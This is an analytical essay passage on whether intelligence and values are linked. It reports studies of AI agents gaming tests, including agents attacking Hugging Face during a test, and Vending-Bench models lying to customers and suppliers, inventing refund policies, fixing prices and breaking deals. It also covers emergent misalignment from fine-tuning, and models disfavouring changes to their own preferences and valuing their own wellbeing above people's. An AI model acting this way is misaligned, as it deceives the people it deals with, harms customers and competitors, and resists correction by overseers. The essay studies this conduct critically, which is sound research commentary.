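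Reward hacking can also do serious harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. The agents' intelligence did not stop them from using disproportionate methods for a goal as trivial as passing a test.

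### A year with a vending machine

In a second group of experiments, researchers give models a goal in ordinary words and observe how they pursue it. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model has to manage stock, set prices, negotiate, and deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In a competitive version, several models run rival machines and can email one another.

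The instruction to make as much money as possible is like one to make as many paperclips as possible. It specifies one quantity and leaves out everything a human manager would take for granted, such as obeying the law and treating customers fairly.

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to test 20 commercial models in this way. They didn't tell the models whether to break or follow rules. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports a broad pattern of misconduct. Some models refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation, and some invented company policies to avoid accepting returns. Three formed a cartel, called it the Bay Street Triumvirate, and fell out when one discovered that another was undercutting the agreed price. Soltes says that the misconduct was deliberate and aimed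 at profit. The working paper is still under peer review.

Heylighen predicts that a language model would never propose turning people into paperclips, and nothing these models did was nearly that strange. They behaved like dishonest shopkeepers, which fits his view that language models draw on what people plausibly do. Their behavior also shows that this gives little protection, because what people plausibly do includes a great deal of harm for money.

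Moral understanding can't affect what an agent does if the agent has decided that using it is too expensive. The simulation charged the models for the text they generated, so thinking cost money. At first they considered refund requests carefully, but later they dismissed most of them, often without looking at them, even though they could have told which customers deserved their money back.

### Better and worse behaviour

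AI models have not consistently behaved better or worse as they have become more capable. The clearest evidence concerns Claude, Anthropic's family of models. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 made a record profit of $8,017.59 in early 2026, well above the previous record of $5,478.16. The model also falsely told a customer that it had paid a refund, deceived suppliers about its past purchases, and tried to coordinate prices with competitors.

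Opus 4.8, which followed in May, was much more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deception or power-seeking that the company had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another recent Claude model. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. Andon Labs' next report, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, describes deception and power-seeking again. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that, in a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

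Those numbers are small. Even if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap that large in either direction would appear in about one comparison in ten. The lies and the plan to control a rival are further evidence that Fable 5 behaved worse, but the exact rates are uncertain.

Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, but this does not show that competition favours bad behaviour, because Opus 4.8 lost money in ways that had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about 30 times as much to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted prices roughly twice as high and often left its machine nearly empty. Andon Labs suspects a problem with memory. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its records more than twice as often and probably lost track of things. At a lower setting it did much better, though still not as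 well as Opus 4.7.

Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won without misconduct, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The report relays a post by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and is not a neutral source, but Andon Labs' own post on Opus 4.8 also lists GPT-5.5 among the models that did better than Opus 4.8 in the competition.

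The trial in July 2026 had a different outcome. Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182. It invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. According to the technology site TechFeed, it broke 11 agreements, compared with 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3, and it let Kimi K3 charge the agreed price for a week without telling it that the deal was off. Unlike Opus 4.6, it did not promise customers refunds and then keep the money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was also unreliable, proposing a minimum price and soon selling below it.

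The model that earned the most in this trial also broke the most agreements, which is evidence against the view that ability and decency have the same source. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are evidence that more capable models are not bound to behave worse. A model's conduct seems to depend a good deal on how the company trained it.

### Reasons and roles

A model may also behave well for a reason that won't last. Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest plan, it usually wrote about the trouble it might get into. Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Claude model, had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than a quick profit. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, agreed to the deal, and then raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%.

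An agent that behaves well only from fear of being caught will stop when it no longer expects to be caught. If the models' written reasoning accurately reflects their motives, Opus 4.8 had less moral motivation than Sonnet 4.5, even though it had a better record than the models just before it. But the reasoning may not reflect their motives, because language models learn from people's explanations of their actions and could produce a plausible explanation for a decision that had some other cause.

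The more basic doubt is whether the models were misbehaving at all. People bluff at poker and bankrupt their friends at Monopoly without being dishonest or cruel. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, and a language model that recognises this may be playing a ruthless trader because the story seems to call for one. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson replies that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from a real business.

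His reply doesn't show that the models would cheat real customers, but it does show why "it was only a game" is a weak assurance from a company that plans to put the same model in charge of real prices and refunds. If a model can play a ruthless trader expertly, it can use its abilities in that role, however it behaves the rest of the time.

Opus 5 did much better in Anthropic's own tests. According to TechFeed, the company found less deception in it than in its other recent models, and gave it a score of 2.3 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 all scored higher. Andon Labs published its results five days later. Both findings could be correct, because a model might be honest in nearly all the situations that Anthropic tried and still lie when it has competitors and a profit target. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and a customer can learn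 little from an average over many situations about the one in which the model has most to gain from lying.

### Changing what a model pursues

Comparing successive versions of Claude does not show whether developers can change a model's aims without changing its abilities, because the versions differ in too many ways. Retraining a single model is more informative. Developers often do this by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples of a particular kind.

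In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. They called this surprising result emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but varying a good deal from one question to another.

Emergent misalignment supports the view that intelligence and values are separable. A little fine-tuning can undo part of what developers have taught a model about being helpful and harmless. If the model's intelligence had depended on its good conduct, the fine-tuning should have made it less intelligent as well as worse behaved. Researchers can't tell whether it did from scores for conduct alone. To show that only the aims had changed, they would have to test the same model's science, mathematics and planning before and after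 fine-tuning.

The same finding also supports the view that values are entangled. Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule to look for a version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well without behaving so badly in general, and they didn't find a convincing one. This suggests that developers can't easily change one of a model's aims and leave the rest alone, the way a driver can change the destination in a navigation system. They also compared the activity inside the model before and after fine-tuning. The change on the training examples overlapped moderately or strongly with the change on the unrelated questions, so the narrow lesson and the wider damage seem to involve some of the same mechanisms.

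They also found that the model's internal activity when it read a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. So what the model becomes through fine-tuning depends partly on what it was like before.

One plausible explanation is that models learn about kinds of people. In human writing, someone who is careless of others in one respect is often careless of them elsewhere, so a model that learns to write like such a person in one area may do so in the rest. A model's values could then all turn bad together while it stayed just as good at chemistry. This explanation links values to one another, but it doesn't show that they are linked to ability, as Railton's argument about a common root requires.

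Linked values could help developers as well as harm them, if training a model to behave well in one area also improves its behavior in others. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that it can. They simulated a citizens' assembly, using American census data to create profiles of its members and working out what each would prefer, and then trained a model to share the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, even in situations that were not part of the training. The members' views were only estimates, but the experiment suggests that deliberate changes to a model's preferences can spread in a direction that people want.

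### Do models have final goals?

So far "aims" has meant little more than patterns in what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues tried to find out whether something more systematic lies behind those patterns. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented these in pairs to 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and made each model choose the one it preferred. They also swapped the order of each pair, in case a model tended to pick whichever came first.

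From the answers they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they allowed every value to vary around an average:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

- P(x over y) is the probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y.
- μ is the average value of an outcome to the model.
- σ is how much that value varies from one answer to the next.
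- Φ converts the result into a probability, using the usual bell curve.

Suppose that the parrot's value has an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and that the value of property rights has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between the averages is 0.8, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the parrot with a probability of Φ(0.8), or about 79%. If one set of values predicts the model's answers to thousands of such questions, the model's preferences are coherent.

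More capable models had more coherent preferences. Preferences are incoherent if they form a circle, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a holiday and the holiday to the parrot. A model that chose at random would do this with a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so with less than 1%. More capable models were also more likely to act on their preferences in open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models chose their most valued option more than 60% of the time.

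This is evidence that language models do more than parrot scraps of opinion, but not that they become wise. The researchers estimated that the preferences of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might deny such preferences if someone asked it directly. The comparisons may therefore reveal something hidden, or a model forced to answer "A" or "B" to odd questions may give answers that have little to do with how it would treat anyone. Either way, values can be consistent and still terrible, as Gibbard's coherent Caligula shows.

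The preferences of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models learned from much the same text. Students who all use one textbook will give increasingly similar answers as they study harder, even where the textbook is wrong. Another possible explanation, though a less simple one, is that intelligence leads all minds to the same values. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need very capable models trained on very different sources, but every leading company trains its models on human writing.

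Another result bears on whether intelligent agents protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare futures in which their own preferences had reversed with other outcomes. Larger models disfavored the reversals more, particularly when the original preferences were strong, as the argument for goal-content integrity predicts. But the models may have been repeating an attitude common in human writing, that people don't want to lose their convictions. The researchers say that their results do not show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

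Even the most coherent of these models is far less single-minded than a paperclip maximiser. If the largest models choose what they value most in somewhat over 60% of open questions, they may not do so in many others. The vending-machine models pursued profit because someone had told them to, so profit was at most a goal for the length of the game. Scoring points doesn't seem to be a goal in itself for o3 either, since METR notes that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests. The cheating looks like a habit from training that carried over to a similar setting.

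These systems are therefore better evidence of how a capable machine behaves when it has a limited task, understands what people would object to and has an opportunity to do it anyway. They are poor examples of a brilliant mind devoted to an absurd final goal. Sometimes the machine refrains, as Opus 4.8 mostly did and GPT-5.5 reportedly did. When it doesn't, the cause is unlikely to be ignorance of ethics.
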